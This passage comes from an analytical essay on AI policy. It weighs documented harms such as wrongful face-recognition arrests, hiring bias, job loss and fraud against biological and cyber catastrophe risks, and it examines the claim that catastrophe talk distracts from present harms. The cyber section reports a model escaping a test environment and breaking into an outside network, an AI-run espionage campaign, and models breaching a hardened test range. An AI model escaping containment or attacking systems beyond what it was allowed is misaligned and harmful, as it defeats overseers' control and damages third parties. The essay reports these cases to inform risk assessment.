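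The software made the first error, but any of several people could have caught it by checking where Williams was on the day of the theft. *The Washington Post* found at least eight such wrongful arrests in the United States by January 2025. There may be more, because reporters can find only the cases in which somebody learned that police had used the technology.

Tests give a better idea of the underlying bias. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which evaluates face recognition programs, found that many of them wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. Britain's National Physical Laboratory reported similar bias in 2025 in the program that police use to search their national database. At one setting, it produced false matches in 5.5% of searches for Black people and 4.0% for Asian people, against 0.04% for white people.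 Laboratory tests cannot show how many false matches end in an arrest, because that depends on what officers do next.

The evidence on hiring is more contradictory than campaigners tend to admit. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) put different names on the same résumés and had three language models match them to job descriptions. The models favored names associated with white people in 85% of the tests and names associated with women in only 11%. In a 2025 study in *PNAS Nexus*, An and colleagues had other models score about 361,000 invented résumés. Those models gave women higher scores than men with the same qualifications and gave Black men lower ones. Black men did badly in both studies, but the results for women conflict. The bias evidently varies with the model and the task, so a result for one hiring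 tool cannot be assumed to hold for others.

Both are also experiments outside any real company. The leading American lawsuit might reveal more, because a court can order a company to hand over its records. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that more than 100 employers that used its screening tools had turned him down. He received one rejection at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after applying. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday, which denies that its tools discriminate, told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue. The judge decided that these applicants had enough in common to sue together, but did not rule on whether the software was biased.

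Researchers can measure how much discrimination AI adds only by comparing it with the recruiters it replaces, who are not neutral either. When Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,000 fictitious applications to large American employers, applicants with distinctively Black names heard back about two percentage points less often than those with white names. A tool that discriminated less than that would reduce the total harm, even if an audit rightly found it biased. However, a flaw in a widely used screening program can shut the same person out of a hundred companies, whereas a prejudiced recruiter affects one company's applicants.

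### Harm to workers

"Harm to workers" covers at least three complaints: that AI takes people's jobs, that it manages workers badly, and that the people who help build it work in poor conditions. The evidence for each has little bearing on the others.

The best-known measurement of job loss is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford. They used monthly records of millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then tracked employment in each age group from before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. They compared workers within the same firm in the same month to rule out the possibility that workers in AI-exposed occupations just happened to be at struggling companies.

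Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to the least exposed occupations, a figure revised to 16% in November 2025. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than assist with them, as one would expect if AI were the cause.

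Other economists doubt that it is. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic began to cut back. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, published in January 2026, Frank and colleagues reported that unemployment risk in exposed occupations was already climbing early in 2022. The Stanford economists had anticipated part of this objection and found the same pattern when they left out technology firms. Their result helps answer the objection about overhiring but does less to explain why the risk began rising before ChatGPT's release.

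Bengio and colleagues cite research from Denmark and the United States that found no relationship between AI and overall employment, and a British study in which firms highly exposed to AI slowed their hiring, particularly for junior posts. These findings can all be consistent with the payroll data, because people in their early twenties in exposed occupations make up a small part of any workforce. Even a 16% fall in their employment would barely change a national total.

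A March 2026 update from Anthropic points the same way. Its economists, Massenkoff and McCrory, found no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI, but they estimated that 22-to-25-year-olds were about 14% less likely than in 2022 to start a job in an exposed occupation. The second result was barely statistically significant, and Anthropic sells the technology being studied. If that result holds up, the harm is mostly jobs that employers never offer, so there is no fired worker to file a complaint. The data also end before companies adopted much more capable models later in 2026.

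*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, by Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, makes the fullest argument for treating these harms as a safety problem. They accept that misuse and existential risk are "pressing", but suggest that the greatest immediate risk may be the disruption of workers' "human agency and economic dignity". They start from the standard economic theory that people save during their working years and borrow in lean ones to keep a steady standard of living, which requires a reasonably predictable career. If AI makes income erratic, they argue, workers will spend less and hoard savings, and those without savings won't be able to adjust at all. They also argue that the gains from AI go mainly to investors and workers with scarce skills.

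Critics also argue that people have some control over the institutions that run an economy because it needs their labor, and that a society that no longer needed their labor could more easily ignore them. Some existential risk researchers share this concern about gradual disempowerment. The critics mostly propose conventional labor policies, such as supporting displaced workers and paying people whose writing or art developers use as training data.

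The argument identifies a real gap, since no red-team test would detect a hiring freeze, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The main figures are a 21% fall in postings for writing and coding jobs after ChatGPT appeared and a 17% fall for image creation jobs after image generators appeared. Both come from online freelance work, where a client can replace a worker immediately without breaking a contract. Bengio and colleagues report a much smaller effect on another platform, where writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. They also cite a study in which demand for machine-learning programmers rose by 24%. Disruption of this size would justify spending on retraining and income support, if those worked. But the paper doesn't compare harm to work with other AI risks, so it can't justify ranking it first.

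Management by algorithm is already widespread. In an OECD survey of more than 6,000 managers, published in 2025, 90% of American firms used at least one program to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The average across four European countries was 79%, and the figure for Japan was 40%. Most managers thought the programs improved their decisions, but more than a quarter said it was unclear who was accountable when a program got something wrong. The survey measures use and opinion, not harm, and the category includes plain scheduling software that few people would call AI.

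A Dutch court case shows the harm more directly. Uber had cut several drivers off its app after its systems flagged them for suspected fraud, and it argued that employees had reviewed each decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the employees' involvement had been "not much more than a purely symbolic act" and ruled for the drivers on most points. A human manager would probably have kept the drivers on for longer, or at least given them a proper hearing. In this respect the case differs from the Dutch benefits scandal, where human officials made matters worse at every stage.

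Data labelers come to harm before a product reaches the public. *Time* reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had used Kenyan workers employed by a contractor, Sama, to label passages describing child abuse, torture and suicide. The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, and some described lasting distress. Their labels were used to build a filter to keep such text away from ChatGPT's users, so in this case the harm came from work that made the product safer.

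Nobody knows how many people do this kind of labeling work. The World Bank estimated in 2023 that between 154 million and 435 million people did online gig work, but that includes programmers, translators and designers. AI companies create the demand for labeling, so the workers' exposure to disturbing material is directly attributable to AI. Their low pay is less directly attributable, because many of them would have earned little in other jobs too. A developer could remedy much of this harm through its contracts, without changing the technology.

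### What the missing numbers do to both sides

Bengio and colleagues conclude that AI-enabled scams, blackmail and sexual images are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. Most of the evidence comes from incident databases, which largely collect press reports. The number of incidents in the OECD's database has risen steeply since 2021, but so has the number of journalists writing about AI. Victims also stay silent out of embarrassment or fear of further harm. Bengio and colleagues also find little agreement among experts on how common AI-enabled extortion is, or how much AI-made child abuse material circulates in schools.

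Everyone, including the critics, should be more careful about how large they say these losses are. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) adjusts the FBI's figures for unreported crimes and adds that AI-enabled fraud cost "another $6.3 billion". That is almost exactly seven times the FBI's figure of $893 million for AI-enabled fraud, and the same multiplier raises the bureau's total from $20.9 billion to $148 billion. Nobody has shown that AI-enabled fraud goes unreported at the same rate as other fraud. The FBI's total also already includes the $893 million, so adding the $6.3 billion to the $148 billion counts AI-enabled fraud twice.

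Figures for child abuse material can mislead even more. America's National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority came from Amazon, which had found the material while scanning data that it meant to use for training models. Those reports did not concern images that an AI system had made.

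Treating a small count as evidence of a small harm would also be wrong. Americans reported about $16 billion in fraud losses of all kinds to the Federal Trade Commission in 2025. Yet the commission has estimated that the true cost in 2024 could have been as high as $195.9 billion, as The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* noted. If most fraud goes unreported, the 956 British reports that mention AI are very weak evidence of how often criminals use it. Low figures for AI crime are therefore not a reason to put catastrophe first, though critics also can't cite the existence of victims as proof that there are many.

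Better data on the two kinds of harm would have to come from different sources. For crimes, police and banks could ask victims more precise questions, and investigators could examine the tools they seize from offenders. Before a model is released, developers and government testers can also check whether it will clone a voice or turn a photograph of a clothed person into a nude image. The UK AI Security Institute has a team that works on criminal misuse.

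Discrimination and harm to workers are much harder to find in advance, because they depend on what an organization does with a model's output. Researchers would need records of who applied, whom the software rejected and what the manager did next, and most employers have no reason to share them. New York City tried to make employers disclose more with a law, in effect since 2023, that requires them to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from 18. The law largely lets employers decide whether their software is covered, so an outsider cannot tell whether the other 373 had no such tool or had decided that theirs wasn't covered.

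## Whether biological and cyber catastrophe is speculation

Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* is a well-known statement of the charge that governments put conjecture ahead of documented harm. Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote the opinion article, which the magazine printed in February 2024 as "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction". They list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software and discrimination in housing and health care, and call such harms "the real threat of artificial intelligence". They argue that AI companies use "pseudoscientific research reports" to steer regulators toward "imaginary scenarios" instead.

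Hanna and Bender mostly attack talk of human extinction, which is not the subject of most official policy. But they also dismiss the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Biden in the summer of 2023. They quote a phrase about curbing "the most significant sources of AI risks" and take it as a hint at "theoretical apocalyptic threats". In the White House fact sheet, the examples right after that phrase are biosecurity and cybersecurity. Their charge of speculation therefore covers two risks on the official list, and there is now evidence on both to test it against.

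They also claim that language models have no understanding of text, "let alone the ability to reason", and work like enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that give stock answers to any question. If that were right, a model could hardly help anyone grow a virus or break into a network.

### Three meanings of "speculative"

People who call a risk speculative may be making any of three complaints:

- The event has never happened. No asteroid has ever destroyed a civilization, for instance.
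- Nobody can estimate its probability. Astronomers can do this for asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know the physics of large ones. Nobody can do it with any confidence for a nuclear war.
- Nobody has shown how it would happen. Everyone knows how a nuclear war would kill people, but an AI system that took over the world would have to get through several steps that no one has demonstrated.

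Calling a harm "documented" addresses only two of these complaints. Fraud with cloned voices, for example, has certainly happened, and it is clear how it works, but estimates of its frequency are poor.

Arvind Narayanan, one of the outside experts who reviewed the British discussion paper before Bletchley, and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that forecasters cannot justify a probability of extinction from AI to a skeptic. Insurers can use records of past accidents among similar drivers, but there is no comparable set of past events for extinction by AI. Astronomers can use theory, but nobody has a reliable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgment, and in one long forecasting tournament the judgments of well-informed people differed by a factor of 100 or more.

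A good track record would not prove that a forecaster judges rare dangers accurately either, as a thought experiment in the essay shows. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event. Another is just as good but never gives a figure below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. Under a common scoring rule, the first forecaster would need to make around a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring better than the second. Someone could therefore exaggerate rare dangers for an entire career without scoring noticeably worse.

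Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on such numbers, because a democratic state must justify limiting people's freedom. They instead favor policies that would be worth having even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

This argument is persuasive about extinction but weaker against the official list. California's SB 53, for example, does not require anyone to put a percentage on a risk. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) accepts that there is little empirical evidence about AI catastrophe but points out that officials can ask experts for things other than probabilities. The uncertainty also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase" existential risk, because that is also a probability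 judgment and is no better supported by past cases. Whether a low or unknown probability can still justify expensive precautions is a separate question.

### Biology

No terrorist group has killed large numbers of people with a biological weapon. Natural pandemics have killed millions, so a suitable pathogen could clearly cause mass deaths. It is uncertain whether AI would enable people to obtain one when they otherwise couldn't. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo and, as far as anyone knows, killed nobody, because it had grown a strain used in animal vaccines. Officials fear that a language model could supply the expertise that such a group lacks.

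Researchers can safely test part of the biological risk by giving beginners harmless laboratory work and seeing whether AI helps. Until recently hardly anyone had done this, since most public studies with human participants tested planning and looking things up, and the few that involved hands-on work were short or had at most ten participants.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a much larger experiment in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. In one group, 77 people could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI.

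The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory, but staff gave them no protocols or scientific instruction. The five tasks modeled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. Staff judged the samples without knowing which group they came from. The researchers had registered their main measure of success in advance, which was whether participants completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

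Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learn to handle cells by watching someone do it.

The lack of a significant difference is only weak evidence that AI didn't help, because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

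Most of the other measures favored AI. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an analysis added afterward, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.6.

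The results count strongly against the idea that a mid-2025 chatbot could teach a student a virologist's skills in a summer. AI might still have helped a little, which could matter if many people tried. The results also don't show how much AI could help someone with scientific training, who would be better at asking the right questions and spotting wrong answers. The participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. They also did not have to obtain their own materials, which British analysts in 2023 had considered a lasting obstacle to sophisticated attacks.

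The trial is also old for this field, since its participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

Developers apply a different standard to newer models, adding safeguards if pre-release tests can't rule out that a model could give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. Several companies did this in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Anthropic did it with Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial. The trial doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong to be cautious, because the plausible range for the effect included more than a doubling.

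By September 2026, Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower of two thresholds, which concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons (*System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*). In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

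A skeptic can fairly object that very few dangers can be ruled out. Being unable to rule out a danger is a reasonable basis for adding a safeguard to a product, since safeguards cost far less than a pandemic, but it is poor evidence that the danger is large. These are also a company's judgments about its own models. Repeating the laboratory trial with the models of late 2026 would provide better evidence than any number of threshold decisions.

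In 2023, the charge of speculation was largely right about biology. Officials had a plausible account of how AI might help an attacker and some tests on paper, but no sizable public experiment had required people to do the laboratory work. The charge is still partly right, because there is no known attack, no credible estimate of how likely one is, and no public demonstration that AI can get novices through the whole process. But even mid-2025 models seem to have helped beginners get further, and developers have released much more capable ones since, so it is no longer fair to call the mechanism imaginary. An official who ranks biology near the top today is relying mainly on how bad a pandemic would be and on what newer models can probably do, which are defensible reasons but not documented harms.

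### Cyberattacks already under way

Cyber catastrophe has a precedent. In 2017, malicious software called NotPetya, which the US and British governments blamed on the Russian military, spread through companies around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, ten times the property damage threshold in SB 53. NotPetya was made without language models, so the open question is how much AI adds to a danger that is already widely accepted.

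Bengio and colleagues report that security analyses by AI companies found both criminals and state-associated groups using AI tools in cyber operations. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes more dramatic cases. In the fall of 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that AI had conducted almost entirely by itself. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, named after a company that hosts AI models, a model escaped from a test environment and broke into an outside organization's live network. By mid-August, suspected Chinese state hackers had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services to the US government and urges it to invest more in AI for attack and defense, so its conclusion that autonomous cyber warfare "has arrived" deserves some caution.

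Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has less commercial interest in raising the alarm. In September, Alexander Martin, a reporter for The Record, wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On November 3, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyberattacks in the coming months. Experts still had not seen attackers exploiting more of the newly discovered flaws, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Up to that point, a critic could have accurately said that the warnings were about capability and that the harm had not followed.

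Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. Martin reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that attackers were combining software that security professionals use for authorized testing with cheap, capable open models. Attackers reportedly used one such tool against the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

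A rise in AI-assisted attacks need not mean more attacks or more damage overall, because some attackers may have switched tools. According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, the tools were easy to detect, and standard precautions would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. These attacks resemble AI-enabled fraud, so this part of the official list is a present harm by the critics' own definition. Many of the victims are ordinary people and small organizations that had not taken basic precautions.

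### What the December 2026 test showed

The strongest evidence about more serious attacks comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models on simulated company networks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on the institute's small, weakly defended network. The institute then built harder networks, the hardest of which, Zero Energy, imitates that of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike earlier networks, it has no deliberately planted weak path for models to find.

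AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that two OpenAI models broke into a test network without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Whether or not this counts as understanding, the models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools.

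AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's own "Critical" cyber rating for both models. That rating is for models that can independently find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, according to *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (Kovacs, 2026).

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that favored the attacker. Testers had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public from using these models for hacking. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI system was responding to alarms. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute intended, so they could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

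Other conditions may have made the test harder than real life. Zero Energy was small and carefully secured, with none of the old, forgotten systems that give attackers an easy way into many real organizations. AISI also noted that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide might have improved the models' results. An outside test, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found clearer limits. On real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges labeled "Hard", up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any in the top tier, "Elite".

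A success in a capability test proves that a model can do something under the conditions of the test. A failure proves less, because other testers might get more out of the same model. Neither result gives the probability of a disaster, which also depends on people and defenses outside the test. To turn the Zero Energy result into a catastrophe, an attacker would need:

- access to a model this capable, with its safeguards removed or defeated
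- a target whose defenders fail to notice or stop an intrusion that may last many hours
- a way to turn control of a network into enormous damage, since taking over one research company's computers would rarely cost anyone a billion dollars

Testers would also have to compare the model with what attackers can already do. Skilled human teams also break into well-defended networks, but they are few and expensive. At the median cost in the AISI test, $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 attempts. If models with this ability become available without safeguards, the number of people who can mount a serious attack could grow very quickly, even if the models never do anything the best human hackers could not.

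For cyberattacks, the charge of speculation was only partly right in 2023. NotPetya had already shown how much damage one attack could do, and British analysts placed cyberattacks among the AI risks most likely to materialize by 2025. AI's ability to carry out a sophisticated attack by itself was still conjecture. By December 2026 it no longer was, and attackers were using AI against real organizations. The critics can still argue that AI-assisted attacks on a catastrophic scale are speculative. Martin's account of the NCSC's warnings includes no AI-assisted attack with losses anywhere near NotPetya's, and nobody has a sound way to estimate when or whether one will come.

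## Whether concern about catastrophe draws attention and resources from present harms

The distraction argument holds that concern about catastrophe, even if the danger is real, has taken up too much of governments' time and drawn attention, money and legal effort away from people whom AI is already hurting. As Roytburg and Miller state the argument, talent, funding and attention are finite, so whatever goes to unlikely disasters is no longer available for present victims, who have to wait.

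People outside AI ethics now make the argument too. In November, Mills (2026) interviewed Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, for the Axios piece *Wharton's Mollick*. Mollick said that people should obviously worry about an AI apocalypse, but that existential risk was "stealing all the attention", though he gave no figures to support this. He wanted policy that would encourage companies to use AI to assist workers instead of replacing them. He also thought people were neglecting the good that AI could do, for instance as a tutor.

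Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, had been harsher in September, after a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic warned on television that humanity might not be here in five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Marcus wrote that a constant focus on the end of the world "has made the situation worse". His main reason was that every such alarm attracts investors and makes the leading AI companies richer and more powerful.

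### The argument taken apart

Marcus's claim about investors is also the first step in the most careful reconstruction of the distraction argument. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, built it from interviews, a blog post and the *Nature* editorial of June 2023. On their reading, talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
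2. It lets technology executives dominate discussion of AI policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
3. It lets AI companies turn public discussion toward future risks.
4. It leads politicians to aim their legislative proposals at AI that does not exist yet.

A second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI causes today. The conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument depends on whether they are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

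Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. Swoboda and colleagues think the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this growth, because it excited investors and alarmed researchers at the same time. That is plausible, though it doesn't rule out Marcus's view that the alarm then attracted some extra money. Swoboda and colleagues add that more investment could pay for work on both present and future problems. They think executives are prominent in policy debates because they already had power and resources, not because of talk about extinction. On the third effect, they find only limited evidence that companies steer discussion toward future risks.

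Swoboda and colleagues' evidence on politicians comes mostly from 2023 and 2024. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, disinformation, fraud and lost jobs. In 2024, Governor Newsom signed several California bills on deepfakes and other faked content but vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk, partly because he thought smaller, specialized models might prove just as disruptive. This evidence was a good answer to the critics at the time, but politicians have since begun to legislate about catastrophe. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor signed a law on frontier models later that year.

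Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second premise, arguing that attention isn't always zero-sum because someone who starts to worry about an extreme risk may begin to notice milder ones. They concede that there could be "some" distraction, and give the example of cleaning biased and toxic text out of training data. This work makes sense to anyone concerned with today's models but may look useless to someone concerned with extinction, so a developer with only one data team would have to choose which concern to prioritize.

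They conclude that the argument's claims are "largely unsupported". That is fair to the argument as they reconstruct it. But a critic could concede the first three effects and still object that an agency with ten analysts has assigned eight of them to bioweapons. The remark about zero-sum attention doesn't answer this objection, because an agency's budget for the year, unlike public interest in AI, usually can't grow to cover new worries.

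Two of the seven authors also have ties to catastrophic-risk work, so the reasoning did not come from neutral observers, though readers can check it for themselves. Risto Uuk listed his affiliation as the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in AI development. Carina Prunkl was later a lead writer of the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

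### What headlines do to readers

Critics use "distraction" to mean either that newspaper readers stop caring about a present harm, such as biased hiring software, or that a ministry stops paying people to investigate it. One can happen without the other, and researchers have much better evidence about readers than about ministries.

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The February experiment had 3,000 American participants, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses before each study, so they could not choose their test after seeing the results.

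One group of participants read five headlines, each with its opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened.

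The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings. Each cell gives the average change, followed by a P value that Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses at once. Researchers usually treat a P value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28, P < 0.01 | not asked | +0.25, P = 0.01 |
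| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18, P < 0.01 | not asked | +0.12, P = 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36, P = 0.37 | +0.07, P = 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42, P = 0.051 | +0.11, P = 0.67 |

The headlines clearly made people think AI more capable of causing an existential disaster, although the effect was weaker when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question on a 10-point scale in Study 3. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, people who read them should have rated those harms lower. The only such drop was in Study 2, where people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a result that just missed significance after the correction. Study 3, which was run partly to check the earlier findings, did not reproduce the drop.

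Study 3 deserves more weight because it was larger, but it did not exactly repeat Study 2. It had no British participants, and each person rated every statement, whereas those in Study 2 rated one statement of each kind. A small effect among British readers therefore remains possible. Hoes and Gilardi say flatly in their title and introduction that there is no distraction, but when they report the results they say only that they found no consistent evidence of it, which is a better description of the data.

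Whichever headlines they had read, people in Study 3 also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones and thought AI was more capable of causing them. They thought the two kinds of harm would matter about equally if they happened. These results give little support to Mollick's worry that panic will leave no room for any other subject, though they only cover people who answer surveys.

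These experiments reveal little about what governments do. Participants read a few headlines once, whereas researchers, companies and campaigners have lobbied officials for years. Participants could also give every danger a ten, but a minister setting the agenda for a two-day summit has to leave most dangers out. Official priorities can also change when public opinion does not, since the public did not choose the topics at Bletchley. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, likewise read the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open what happens to agendas, funding, expertise and regulation.

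### Where the money went

For institutions, Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on an analysis from late 2023 by Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and was closer to the catastrophic-risk side. Grunewald had noticed that people on both sides kept making confident claims about distraction without checking. He looked at what had happened since that spring, when extinction became a mainstream topic, and assembled five kinds of evidence:

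- In policy, Biden's executive order had made room for bias, fraud, privacy and job loss, and members of Congress had introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights. The Bletchley summit pointed the other way, since three of its four roundtables on risk concerned subjects related to existential risk.
- Google searches for well-known AI ethics researchers and organizations had mostly held steady or risen. A simple statistical model suggested that interest in existential risk might have reduced interest in copyright, but most of the effects it estimated were too small to distinguish from zero.
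- AI ethics advocates were gaining followers on Twitter faster than before.
- Foundations were still paying for AI ethics. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, $1.33 million over three years. Its previous grant, in 2021, had been $570,000 over five.
- Environmentalism offered a possible parallel, because people seldom accuse climate campaigners of distracting from habitat loss. Grunewald did not find this convincing. He suspected that the few people who care only about local damage do resent the attention that climate change gets.

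Grunewald called each piece of evidence weak alone but thought that together they gave some reason to doubt the distraction argument. Follower counts and searches measure fame more than influence. Grants take months to arrange, so those made in summer 2023 could hardly reflect a shift in attitudes that began that spring.

In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, ending its provisions on bias and fraud as well as its reporting duties for developers of the most powerful models. If the present-harms and catastrophe agendas had been competing for government attention and resources, one would expect the loss of one to help the other, but a president hostile to regulation removed both sets of rules.

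Recent figures are easier to find for philanthropy. On November 1, 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current effects. Two years later, a coalition of ten, including Ford and MacArthur, pledged $500 million over five years, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025). That averages $100 million a year, and the money also has to cover the arts, education and security. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI grants $18 million to advance people-centered AI*, the first $18 million went to public education about AI, policy research, journalism and help for communities that want a say in AI standards.

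Money for preventing catastrophe has grown much faster. Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until 2025), the largest private funder of such work, committed $168 million to AI safety, security and the training of new researchers in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, as much as the people-centered coalition plans to spend in three and a half years.

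Other donors are increasing their giving too. Manifund, a grantmaking platform that keeps a list of AI safety funders, expects Longview Philanthropy to give $200 million in 2026, up from $60 million. It expects $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing to the field in 2025. These are rough forecasts. According to notes in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, one estimate doubles a half-year figure, and the figures leave out grants that funders keep private.

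Critics are therefore right that the balance has shifted far toward catastrophe. Private donors now give perhaps ten times as much to work on catastrophe as to people-centered AI, although neither category exactly matches a side of the dispute. But funding for present harms has also grown, and the new money for catastrophe apparently came from different donors, since none of the ten foundations in the 2025 coalition appears among the 13 funders in Manifund's table. If Coefficient Giving had never taken an interest in AI, its money would more likely have gone to global health or animal welfare, which it also funds, than to lawsuits over biased hiring software.

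Work on catastrophe and work on present harms can still compete indirectly when they have separate donors. A graduate who could work on either subject will notice which one has more fellowships and better salaries. Organizations with larger budgets can also send more people to meet officials, which may influence public spending.

### Laws against present and future harms

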